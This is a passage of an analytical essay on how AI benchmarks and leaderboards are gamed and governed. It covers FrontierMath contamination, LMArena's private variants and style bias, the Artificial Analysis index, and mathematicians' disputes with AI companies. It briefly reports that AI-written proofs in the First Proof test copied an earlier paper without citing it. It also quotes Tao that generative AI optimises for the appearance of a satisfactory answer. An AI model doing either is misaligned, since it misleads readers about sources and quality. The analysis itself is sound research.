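| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the problems in the first column of results. They did worse on those problems in Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds no evidence of overfitting. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant.

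The samples are small, however, and by a rough calculation the 10-point difference on Tiers 1–3 is compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. The held-out Tier 4 problems might also be easier. The results make large-scale memorisation unlikely but do not rule out a modest benefit. OpenAI also has the text of all the problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could have tuned its models to that kind of question, which would raise both columns.

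Epoch AI changed its terms for a later collection of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. It promises to offer the programs that check solutions to everyone on the same terms, for a fee, and never exclusively to one company. This keeps industry money in the project without giving any one sponsor an advantage.

### Why companies say they need their own tests

Few other organisations could afford a test like GDPval. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of skilled work. If every comparison cost the $86 that Patwardhan and colleagues estimate for an expert's first review of a task, grading one model would cost about $170,000.

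Companies can also argue that keeping a test private helps keep it accurate. SWE-bench Verified went wrong partly because its tasks and solutions were public, and the tasks in Expert-SWE avoid this problem if OpenAI doesn't train on them. Companies also have the staff and models to find faults that a test's makers missed, as OpenAI's two audits showed.

The companies' best argument is that they need accurate results themselves. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to release. If it misjudges a model, it may release something dangerous or waste money on the wrong research.

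This is a good reason to believe that companies want to know how capable their models are, but a weaker reason to trust what they publish, because a company can test carefully for its own use and announce only the flattering results. Better internal tests might help it choose which public tests to leave out of its announcements. Outsiders cannot check a score on a private test, and they might not notice if Expert-SWE disappeared from the next announcement after a bad result.

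### Do companies come first on their own tests?

If companies bias their tests, their models should do unusually well on them. The published results are mixed:

| Test | Made or commissioned by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of GPT-5 |
| GDPval, April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 51.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 43.8% |
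| FrontierScience | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 came first |
| CursorBench 3.1 | Cursor | Composer 2.5 63.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 64.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | Cognition's SWE-2 came sixth of eight |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports the FrontierScience result, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports the CursorBench scores. OpenAI, Cursor and Cognition all published results in which another company beat them on their own test, which counts against crude rigging. Publishing such results can also be good for business, since Cursor sells access to the models that beat Composer, and a test looks more credible if its maker does not win.

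A company may also come first because it has the best model, so it is more informative to compare its results on its own tests with its results on other people's. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 4.6 points on GDPval and by 7.9 and 12.5 points on the two parts of FrontierMath. Those leads are within the range of its results on outsiders' tests, which ran from 13.3 points ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 5.7 points behind on SWE-Bench Pro. But GPT-5.5 had much larger leads, of 28.3 and 41.8 points, on two parts of MRCR v2, OpenAI's own test of how well models find details in long texts. This could be because the test suits OpenAI's models or because GPT-5.5 is better with long texts, although Opus 4.7 led by more than 3 points on the shorter versions of Graphwalks, another test with long inputs.

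This evidence is weak either way. There are only a few such tests, a point on one isn't equivalent to a point on another, and companies may never have published the tests on which they did badly. Bias would be easiest in internal tests, but these usually have no competitors' scores. The evidence that companies select which results to emphasise is much stronger than the evidence that they rig the tests.

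### An audit trail for every score

Under Ganhotra's rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", every score would come with a second score on the cleaner part of the test. It would also come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. He would apply the rule to companies' internal tests too.

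Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and a similar coding test. Models did better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. A check for leaked test problems can reveal such gaps, but a customer who saw only the overall score would not know about them.

The rule would help with internal tests even if the questions stayed secret. OpenAI could reveal how many tasks Expert-SWE has, who wrote them and how often its graders disagree without giving away any answers. But the company would be writing its own audit trail, so customers would still have to trust it unless an outsider could inspect the tasks. An audit trail for each score also wouldn't prevent selective reporting, because a company could document eight wins perfectly and leave out eight losses. To prevent that, it would have to commit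 to reporting the same tests at every launch, whatever the results.

The effect of audits on small developers depends on who has to do them. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks. At an hour per review, the 1,430 reviews would take one person about nine months of full-time work. If the benchmark's maker does this once and publishes a verdict on each task, a small developer can calculate its score on the sound tasks in minutes. If everyone who publishes a score has to arrange an audit, only large companies will be able to afford it. Small developers also often start from another company's model, and they cannot search that company's training data for leaked questions.

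Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would find parts of the rule easier to meet. Outsiders can check these models for memorised answers without asking permission. Evaluators can also run them on their own computers and keep secret questions there, whereas testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. But the models that are easiest to examine will also have the most recorded faults. Unless customers count a missing leak check against a model, the rule could make closed models look cleaner than open ones just because outsiders haven't been able to check them.

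## Public leaderboards and the votes of users

Customers who do not want to rely on AI companies' grading of their own models can turn to a leaderboard run by someone else. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project from the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. It relies on visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie.

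Users of LMArena ask new questions every day, so a company cannot simply memorise a fixed set of answers, and the users decide which answers are good. By May 2025, the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models (LMArena, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

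### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor rating, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

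R is the leaderboard rating, which rises by 400 points each time the strength grows tenfold. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely.

If model A has a rating of 1,450 and model B has 1,350, A should win 64% of their battles. A should beat model C, rated 1,250, 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4% of battles, so small gaps near the top of the leaderboard matter little to a user.

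The prediction for A and C depends on the recorded battles being a fair sample, the questions being similar throughout, and a chain of common opponents connecting any two models.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick with a rating near the top of the leaderboard, but the model that earned the rating was not the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta had entered an experimental version customised "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the Arena. That month, TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of them months old.

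Visitors voted for the experimental model because they preferred its answers, but customers who relied on its rating could not get that model.

### Private tests and unequal data

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how much testing went on behind the published ratings. They combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models, and the study began when they noticed that one of Cohere's models was getting few battles.

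To find private tests, the researchers collected 5,800 battles in early 2025 and asked each unnamed model who had made it. Models can get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. They also found 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. A developer could withdraw any variant and keep its score secret.

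Cohere then entered the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. It also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that can enter several variants and publish only one can therefore gain some places by luck, and more by finding the version voters like best.

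Arena also decides how often each model appears. At their peaks, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. More battles bring a developer more users' questions and votes, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated how this data was divided:

| Recipient | Share of all Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
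| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the questions in the Arena. Private variants added to a developer's share, because each one received questions too. Cohere received 5.9% of the questions with one variant and 19.4% with three.

Past questions are useful because some are asked again. In January, visitors repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 questions word for word. To see how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, using a different amount of Arena data for each. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena users. For each question, GPT-4o chose between the copy's answer and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

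| Arena data in the training mix | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain was specific to the Arena. But MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion, because practice at answering people's questions would hardly teach a model more law or chemistry. The experiment also did not test whether the copies became more helpful to chatbot users elsewhere.

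Finally, Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. It had dropped about 88% of the open-weight models and 89% of the open-source ones, compared with 80% of the proprietary ones, a modest difference. Removal matters because the mix of questions changes. The share of questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If Arena removed early a model that was good at Russian, the model would keep a rating based mostly on other languages. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of question, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

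### LMArena's reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organisers disputed six claims. Five of these disputes are about facts.

LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. The two figures differ mostly because they count different models. The 8.9% in the current version of the paper covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

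LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the advantage from private testing. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points, and LMArena objected that this depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. The paper is also inconsistent, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

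That estimate accounts only for luck. If voters really do prefer some variants, the most popular one will keep its lead however many new votes it gets. LMArena accepts this and considers it a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. It is a benefit only if the answers voters like best are the best answers.

LMArena pointed out that the scores of Cohere's two identical entries did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but it does not answer the criticism that a company could hide the lower score.

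LMArena was also right that the 112% rise in the training experiment was on ArenaHard, where a language model judges the answers, and not in the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had used ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the Arena's.

The last factual dispute was whether the testing policy was secret. LMArena had published it on 1 March 2024, and that April Willison (2024) quoted a passage about testing unreleased models anonymously. The passage does not mention that many variants could be entered at once, and LMArena promised in its reply to state this explicitly. Outsiders could therefore know that private testing took place, but not its scale.

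The remaining dispute is about fairness. LMArena said that it treated all developers alike because any of them could enter as many variants as its system could handle, and that large companies entered more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But some of those were entered for the study, and Cohere had never tested a model privately before then. An equal right to enter variants also gives a bigger advantage to a company that has 27 of them to enter.

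LMArena added that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This makes sense for a website that relies on volunteers, but it also gives the leading companies more data, which can help them stay ahead.

LMArena first responded on social media that it published a score only for the model a company released. This disappointed Willison, who thought the problem was that the other scores were hidden. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and the score of each.

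### What changed in the rules

LMArena changed several rules after the dispute. Singh and colleagues had made five main recommendations, and the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, follow some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the results for unreleased models only to their developer |
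| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | There are no quotas, and Arena may drop a model that is outdated, unavailable or worse than cheaper ones |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty about the ratings | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
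| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has dealt more firmly with the problem in the Maverick case. A company that wants a rating published before it releases a model must confirm in writing that the tested and released models will be identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Arena also labels a model it first tested anonymously "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began giving less weight to the most frequent battles in July 2025, so that frequent appearances distort the ratings less.

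Arena may have become less open about its voting data. In May 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July. In the April 2026 version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it promises only "a fraction of the data". Customers still cannot find out how many variants a company tried before it released the winner.

### Length, lists and emoji

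The Arena's organisers had asked in 2024 why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that the length and formatting of answers strongly affected the votes. They corrected for this by adding terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. With a single feature x, such as length, the corrected model looks like this:

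$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\beta_i-\beta_j+\gamma(x_i-x_j)]}}$$

Here β is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, and γ measures how much voters favour the feature. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of their battles. The ordinary method would give it a 70-point lead. If longer answers tend to win 60% of the time whichever model writes them, γ accounts for the whole advantage and the two models tie. The calculation can separate the two effects because each model sometimes writes the shorter answer.

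The ranking changed after the correction. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone because newer models had become more expressive. The evidence that voters reward agreeableness is weaker than the evidence that they reward length. Arena acknowledges that warm answers may also tend to be better answers, and that vote data alone cannot fully separate warmth from quality. A long answer may also win because it contains something useful, in which case the correction removes credit the model deserved.

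The correction also shifts some authority from the voters to Arena's staff, who decide that visitors' preference for lists and longer answers should not count. In August 2025, though, they left the correction out of the default ranking for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

Style might matter less if voters also noticed mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had bad grammar. Wu and Aji suggested scoring accuracy and other qualities separately. This made language models better judges, especially of accuracy, but it did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements, perhaps because they could not spot the errors even when they looked for them.

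*When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) gives an extreme example of an answer written to win votes. Asked what time it is, a model responds with bold text, emoji, bullet points and several options. Heiner works for Surge AI, which runs a rival writing leaderboard judged by professional writers, so he has an interest in how vote-based leaderboards compare with it.

### Who votes and what they cannot judge

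Arena's voters are volunteers, and no one chose them to represent chatbot users. Singh and colleagues describe them as skewing towards software developers. In a published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited questions to 12,000 characters, which excluded work on long documents. In November 2025, it classed only 5.5% of questions as expert-level.

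Arena now has separate rankings for eight fields of work, including law and medicine. It sorts the questions by subject, so a medical question need not come from a doctor. People often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give may see one answer that says 30 days and another that says it depends on the lease. The tenant can tell which is clearer but may not know which is right. Similarly, a visitor can see that a program runs but not that it will be hard to change next year, the kind of fault maintainers found in METR's study.

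Some votes do not reflect the quality of the answers. Arena found that voters in one type of battle favoured the model on the left, and corrected for this in the same way as for style. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns look abnormal. Singh and colleagues cite research by Huang and colleagues showing that users can work out which model wrote an answer and vote for it, at low cost. Heiner repeats stories about companies hiring people to do this, but offers no proof.

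Arena has partly stopped relying on votes to rank agents, which may work through a long series of steps. Its Agent Arena leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, uses signs such as whether people download the files a model makes or object to what it does. One score measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit. In October 2026 Arena replaced that score with the rate of failed commands, as judged by a language model, and many models moved up or down. The new definition seems better, but Arena's staff, rather than its users, chose it.

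Willison also discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to rank models by how much customers use them on OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between models. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first by that measure and 20th on the Arena. OpenRouter's customers have a reason to choose carefully, because they use the models for real work. But they also care about price, and Willison notes that a single large customer could change the ranking by switching models.

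### Artificial Analysis and the cost of independence

Other public leaderboards do not use votes. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Version 5, introduced in October 2026, has nine tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter of the index. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of it.

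Claude Opus 5.5 came first on the index with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. That order depends on how the tests are weighted. Opus scored 46% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, while Astra scored 42% and 63%. Each test counts for 15% of the index. If a customer who does no coding moved FrontierCode's weight to the science test, Opus would rise to about 60.0 and Astra to about 60.2. Because the published scores are rounded, the two would be practically level.

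The choice of tests had a much larger effect on the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model, which was 3 points in version 4.3 and 12 in version 5. Open models may have been doing well by memorising public questions, though the results on individual tests do not clearly support this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (though its developer had not yet released the weights), was furthest behind on two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, but came first on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The new tests may instead cover work that open models do badly. In either case, the gap grew between September and November largely because the index changed.

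The single score also does not include cost. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, for $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, for $0.98. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27 per task. Artificial Analysis publishes these costs, which will matter more to many customers than the order of the top three.

Artificial Analysis also chooses when to change its index. In September it said it had delayed updates to keep the index stable during several major launches. It then dropped a saturated science test, GPQA Diamond, and gave more weight to held-out tests. Waiting avoids the suspicion that a change was meant to help or hurt a particular new model, but it also keeps a saturated test in the index for longer.

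An independent organisation also has to fund its tests. Heiner estimates that 1,000 coding tasks at 60 hours each would cost $15 million, or $250 an hour, and that replacing a third of them would cost another $5 million a year. At that rate, the 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 would cost at least $1.3 million, if each took the 40 hours that maintainers spent on tasks for the first version. Few independent organisations could afford nine such tests.

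Artificial Analysis reduces the cost by using tests that others have made. It wrote two of the tests itself, which count for 30% of the index. Three borrowed tests count for another 30%. Cognition, whose own coding model competes in such rankings, made FrontierCode. Surge AI made GDP.pdf, and Scale AI, which sells training data, made HLE-Diamond with the Center for AI Safety. Running a borrowed test independently prevents its maker from inflating the scores, but the maker has still decided what the task is and what counts as success.

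Artificial Analysis got its early money from Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Friedman also paid for the pilot of FrontierMath. Latent Space describes the company's business as independent evaluation sold as a service. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis also launched an index for cyber defence with four partners, including IBM and NVIDIA, which make AI models. Partners contributed some of the index's benchmarks. A reader would need to know which partner supplied which test to judge the result, though this does not show that the company favours its partners.

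In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is. He writes that AI companies have a fairly clear method for raising a score, but nobody has an equally clear method for making a meaningful benchmark at the frontier. In his lecture slides, Lambert adds that popular benchmarks reflect the training methods of their time, and that they moved from chat to mathematics and code, and then to agents.

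Version 5 fits this pattern, since tests in which the model uses tools count for 70% of it. An independent organisation may therefore choose its tests freely and still follow the companies it measures. That is not necessarily a fault, because customers want agents too, but it gives less reason to hope that outsiders will set their own direction.

### What rankings did to law schools

A ranking can also change the things it ranks. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used interviews with deans, other staff and professors to study how American law schools responded to the yearly *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. Many of those interviewed thought the ranking was a poor measure of education, but they followed it closely because applicants, employers and university presidents did.

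Some schools simply gamed the ranking. It counted only full-time students' test scores, so some schools moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate. Schools also made deeper changes, moving scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores and spending more on marketing to the people who filled in the magazine's reputation survey.

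Espeland and Sauder describe two effects of ranking schools. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Two schools may be almost equally good, but the one that ranks higher attracts better applicants and more money, and in time it becomes better. Second, a single scale changes how people think about differences. A school that trains lawyers for poor rural areas comes to look worse than other schools rather than different from them.

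AI leaderboards offer similar rewards. Meta's customised Maverick, like the part-time programmes, improved a published number without improving what the public got. Unequal data could also make the rankings self-fulfilling, if leading models appear in more battles and their developers use the extra data to improve them. A model that gives short, plain answers, which some people want, would look worse on the uncorrected Arena ranking, so its developer would have a reason to change it.

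Unlike the professors who rated law schools, who knew each school's previous rank, Arena's visitors do not know which model they are judging, so a model's fame should affect their votes less.

The number of rankings matters as well. In *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), Sauder and Espeland compared law schools with business schools, which several publications ranked in different ways. No single ranking had as much power over the business schools, and a school that did badly in one could point to another. AI companies are in a similar position. Six different models came first on at least one of the nine tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index. This makes it harder for any one scoreboard to define a good model, but it also lets more companies claim a first place in their launch announcements.

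## Mathematicians, buyers and governments as rival judges

Mathematicians, customers and governments each want a say in what counts as a good result from an AI model. Unlike most companies and leaderboards that test the models, they have to live with the results. Mathematicians pushed hardest for a say in 2026, because AI companies had started using open problems in mathematics as a test.

### The declaration of 25 Fields medallists

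Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a joint declaration on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days.

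The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies solving them "as a benchmark". In the past, nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that mathematicians understood something better. Others then spent years explaining and simplifying the proof, until students could learn it from a textbook. A model can now supply a proof without that understanding or explanation. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that mass-producing answers will damage the field they were supposed to enrich. They also point out that they often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills.

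Tao had explained how this could happen a month earlier, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Mathematicians want to solve problems, build theories, train successors and understand the world. Progress on one of these aims used to bring progress on the others, so they could count solved problems and leave the other aims unstated. Tao quotes Strathern's sentence and gives two reasons to expect AI to break this connection: generative AI optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory answer, and the industry rewards achievements that are easy to quote.

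He divides problem-solving into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone checks that it is correct.
3. Someone writes it up so that others can follow it.
4. Other mathematicians digest it and accept it.
5. The field works it into its standard theory.

According to Tao, only the first stage was ever an explicit goal. AI speeds up the early stages much more than the last two. Suppose mathematicians can absorb 20 major results a year. If AI raises the number of problems solved each year from 20 to 100, they still absorb only 20. An online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

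Open problems have become a poor test of whether people understand more mathematics than they did last year, though they are still a very good test of whether a model can prove theorems. Goodhart's law therefore applies here to measuring progress in mathematics, not to measuring the models.

### Replies from Gowers, Nguyen and others

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the declaration. Gowers (2026) explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that mathematicians have always had different aims. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others mainly want to understand and value problems because they help with that. He worried that the declaration would treat the temperament of a large share of mathematicians, including his own, as "wrong". He has contacts at OpenAI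 and gets free access to its best public models, but the company has never paid him.

Gowers's objection makes the medallists' argument harder to use as a standard, because mathematicians disagree about whether "understanding gained" should replace "problems solved" as the goal. But Gowers does not dispute that people learn by working on problems. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and he later understood a related topic better because he had discovered part of it himself.

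Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less worried. In his reply in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that ideas of understanding and even of valid proof have changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and they routinely use theorems they have not digested. The proof of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen also counts it as a discovery if famous problems turn out to be easy for a machine.

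Nguyen's employer sells the kind of system he is defending, though that does not make him wrong. His comparison with the classification of finite simple groups is weaker than it looks. No one person could absorb that whole proof, but people wrote the parts and could answer questions about them, whereas with an AI proof there may be nobody to ask. His reply works better against the idea that a theorem is worthless until people understand its proof, since an engineer or another mathematician can use a true result without knowing why it is true.

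Some critics think mathematicians set this target themselves. The economist Joshua Gans notes in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that mathematicians picked the Millennium problems and offered a million dollars for solving each. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose response appeared beside Nguyen's, adds that universities have long judged people by their publication lists. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

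If proofs no longer show understanding, mathematicians need something else to reward. In a guest post on Tao's blog, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes videos about mathematics, proposes the "motivated explanation". It introduces a definition only after showing the problem it solves, whereas a proof can start with a definition that seems to come from nowhere. It may also begin with a simple idea that turns out to be wrong. A judge can ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from.

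Sanderson concedes that judging explanations is less clear-cut than checking proofs. Lean, a programming language in which computers can verify proofs, has no equivalent for explanations. Judges would have to rely on opinion, and models could be trained to please them. Tao already thinks that AI can polish a proof too much, removing the awkward passages that show a reader where the difficulty lies. Mathematicians care more about good explanations than about verified proofs, but they would have to measure them less precisely.

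### Measurement, credit and control

The medallists' complaint about proxies is a valid but limited point about measurement. In his essay, Tao also complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. Solving 100 of 120 attempted problems would be a very different result from solving 100 of 5,000.

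Their complaint that rushed announcements fail to cite earlier work is about credit. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI systems on research problems, provides good evidence for it. Several solutions to one problem borrowed phrases from an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, and reused its labels, but never cited it. The researchers say they would have flagged a human's solution like this for plagiarism. The uncredited copying does not make the proofs less correct, so better measurement would not settle the complaint.

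The companies decide which problems to work on, when to announce the answers and who may use the model. Mathematicians had raised the broader worry about this control before the summer in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could check.

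### A test that mathematicians run themselves

First Proof, the project behind that test, gives mathematicians far more authority than a declaration can. In the second round, in spring 2026, researchers contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September. The organisers ran every system on their own cloud account, with a 24-hour limit, so that nobody could help the models.

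The organisers gave the 39 solutions animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had written them. About 30 experts then refereed them, two or three to each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry.

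*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system, a combination of several companies' models built by academics in Zurich and Aarhus, solved six or seven of the ten problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. With so few problems, a gap of two could easily be luck.

The organisers could not make companies take part, and only OpenAI and three academic groups accepted the rules. These limited the test to publicly available models or systems built from them, so it did not cover the unreleased models that were about to produce the most famous results. First Proof also took unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, though publishing the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs makes favouritism easier to spot.

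Abouzaid and colleagues write that inventing good questions and concepts matters at least as much as proving theorems, but they know of no way to test it, so they tested proofs. Mathematicians controlled this benchmark from start to finish, but they still had to use the proxy that the medallists would soon criticise.

### What OpenAI accepted and what it did not

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) insists that the group is independent of every AI company, but it has no power over any of them.

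The group's first task was to advise on a large batch of results. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI said the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes solution had also resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and set out its advice in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A week later OpenAI released results with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, where it said it had drawn on this advice.

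| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | OpenAI will continue, and calls such testing important |
| Put the results in a repository that no AI company controls | It used its own GitHub repository and is exploring alternatives |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | It published statistics on the number of attempted problems |
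| Give the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | It gave ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing |
| Provide computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | It provided them for many of the results |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, with existing non-profit bodies choosing the projects | It will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

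OpenAI conceded the most on disclosure, which also does the most to improve measurement, but conceded nothing on its right to test private models. Stopping those tests would not make any score more accurate, and outsiders would know less about what the models can do. AGMAI asked for the tests to stop because most mathematicians cannot use the models, rather than to improve measurement.

### Buyers who test models on their own work

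A customer needs to know which model will do its own work acceptably, and it can decide that without settling what mathematics or programming is for. The survey that Ganhotra cites found that many large firms consult outside benchmark scores. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Arena, reported in 2025 that enterprise buyers treated such scores as only one factor, alongside their own test data and feedback from their developers. That report relies on what executives at fairly large firms say they do, so it is weak evidence about which factor decides a purchase.

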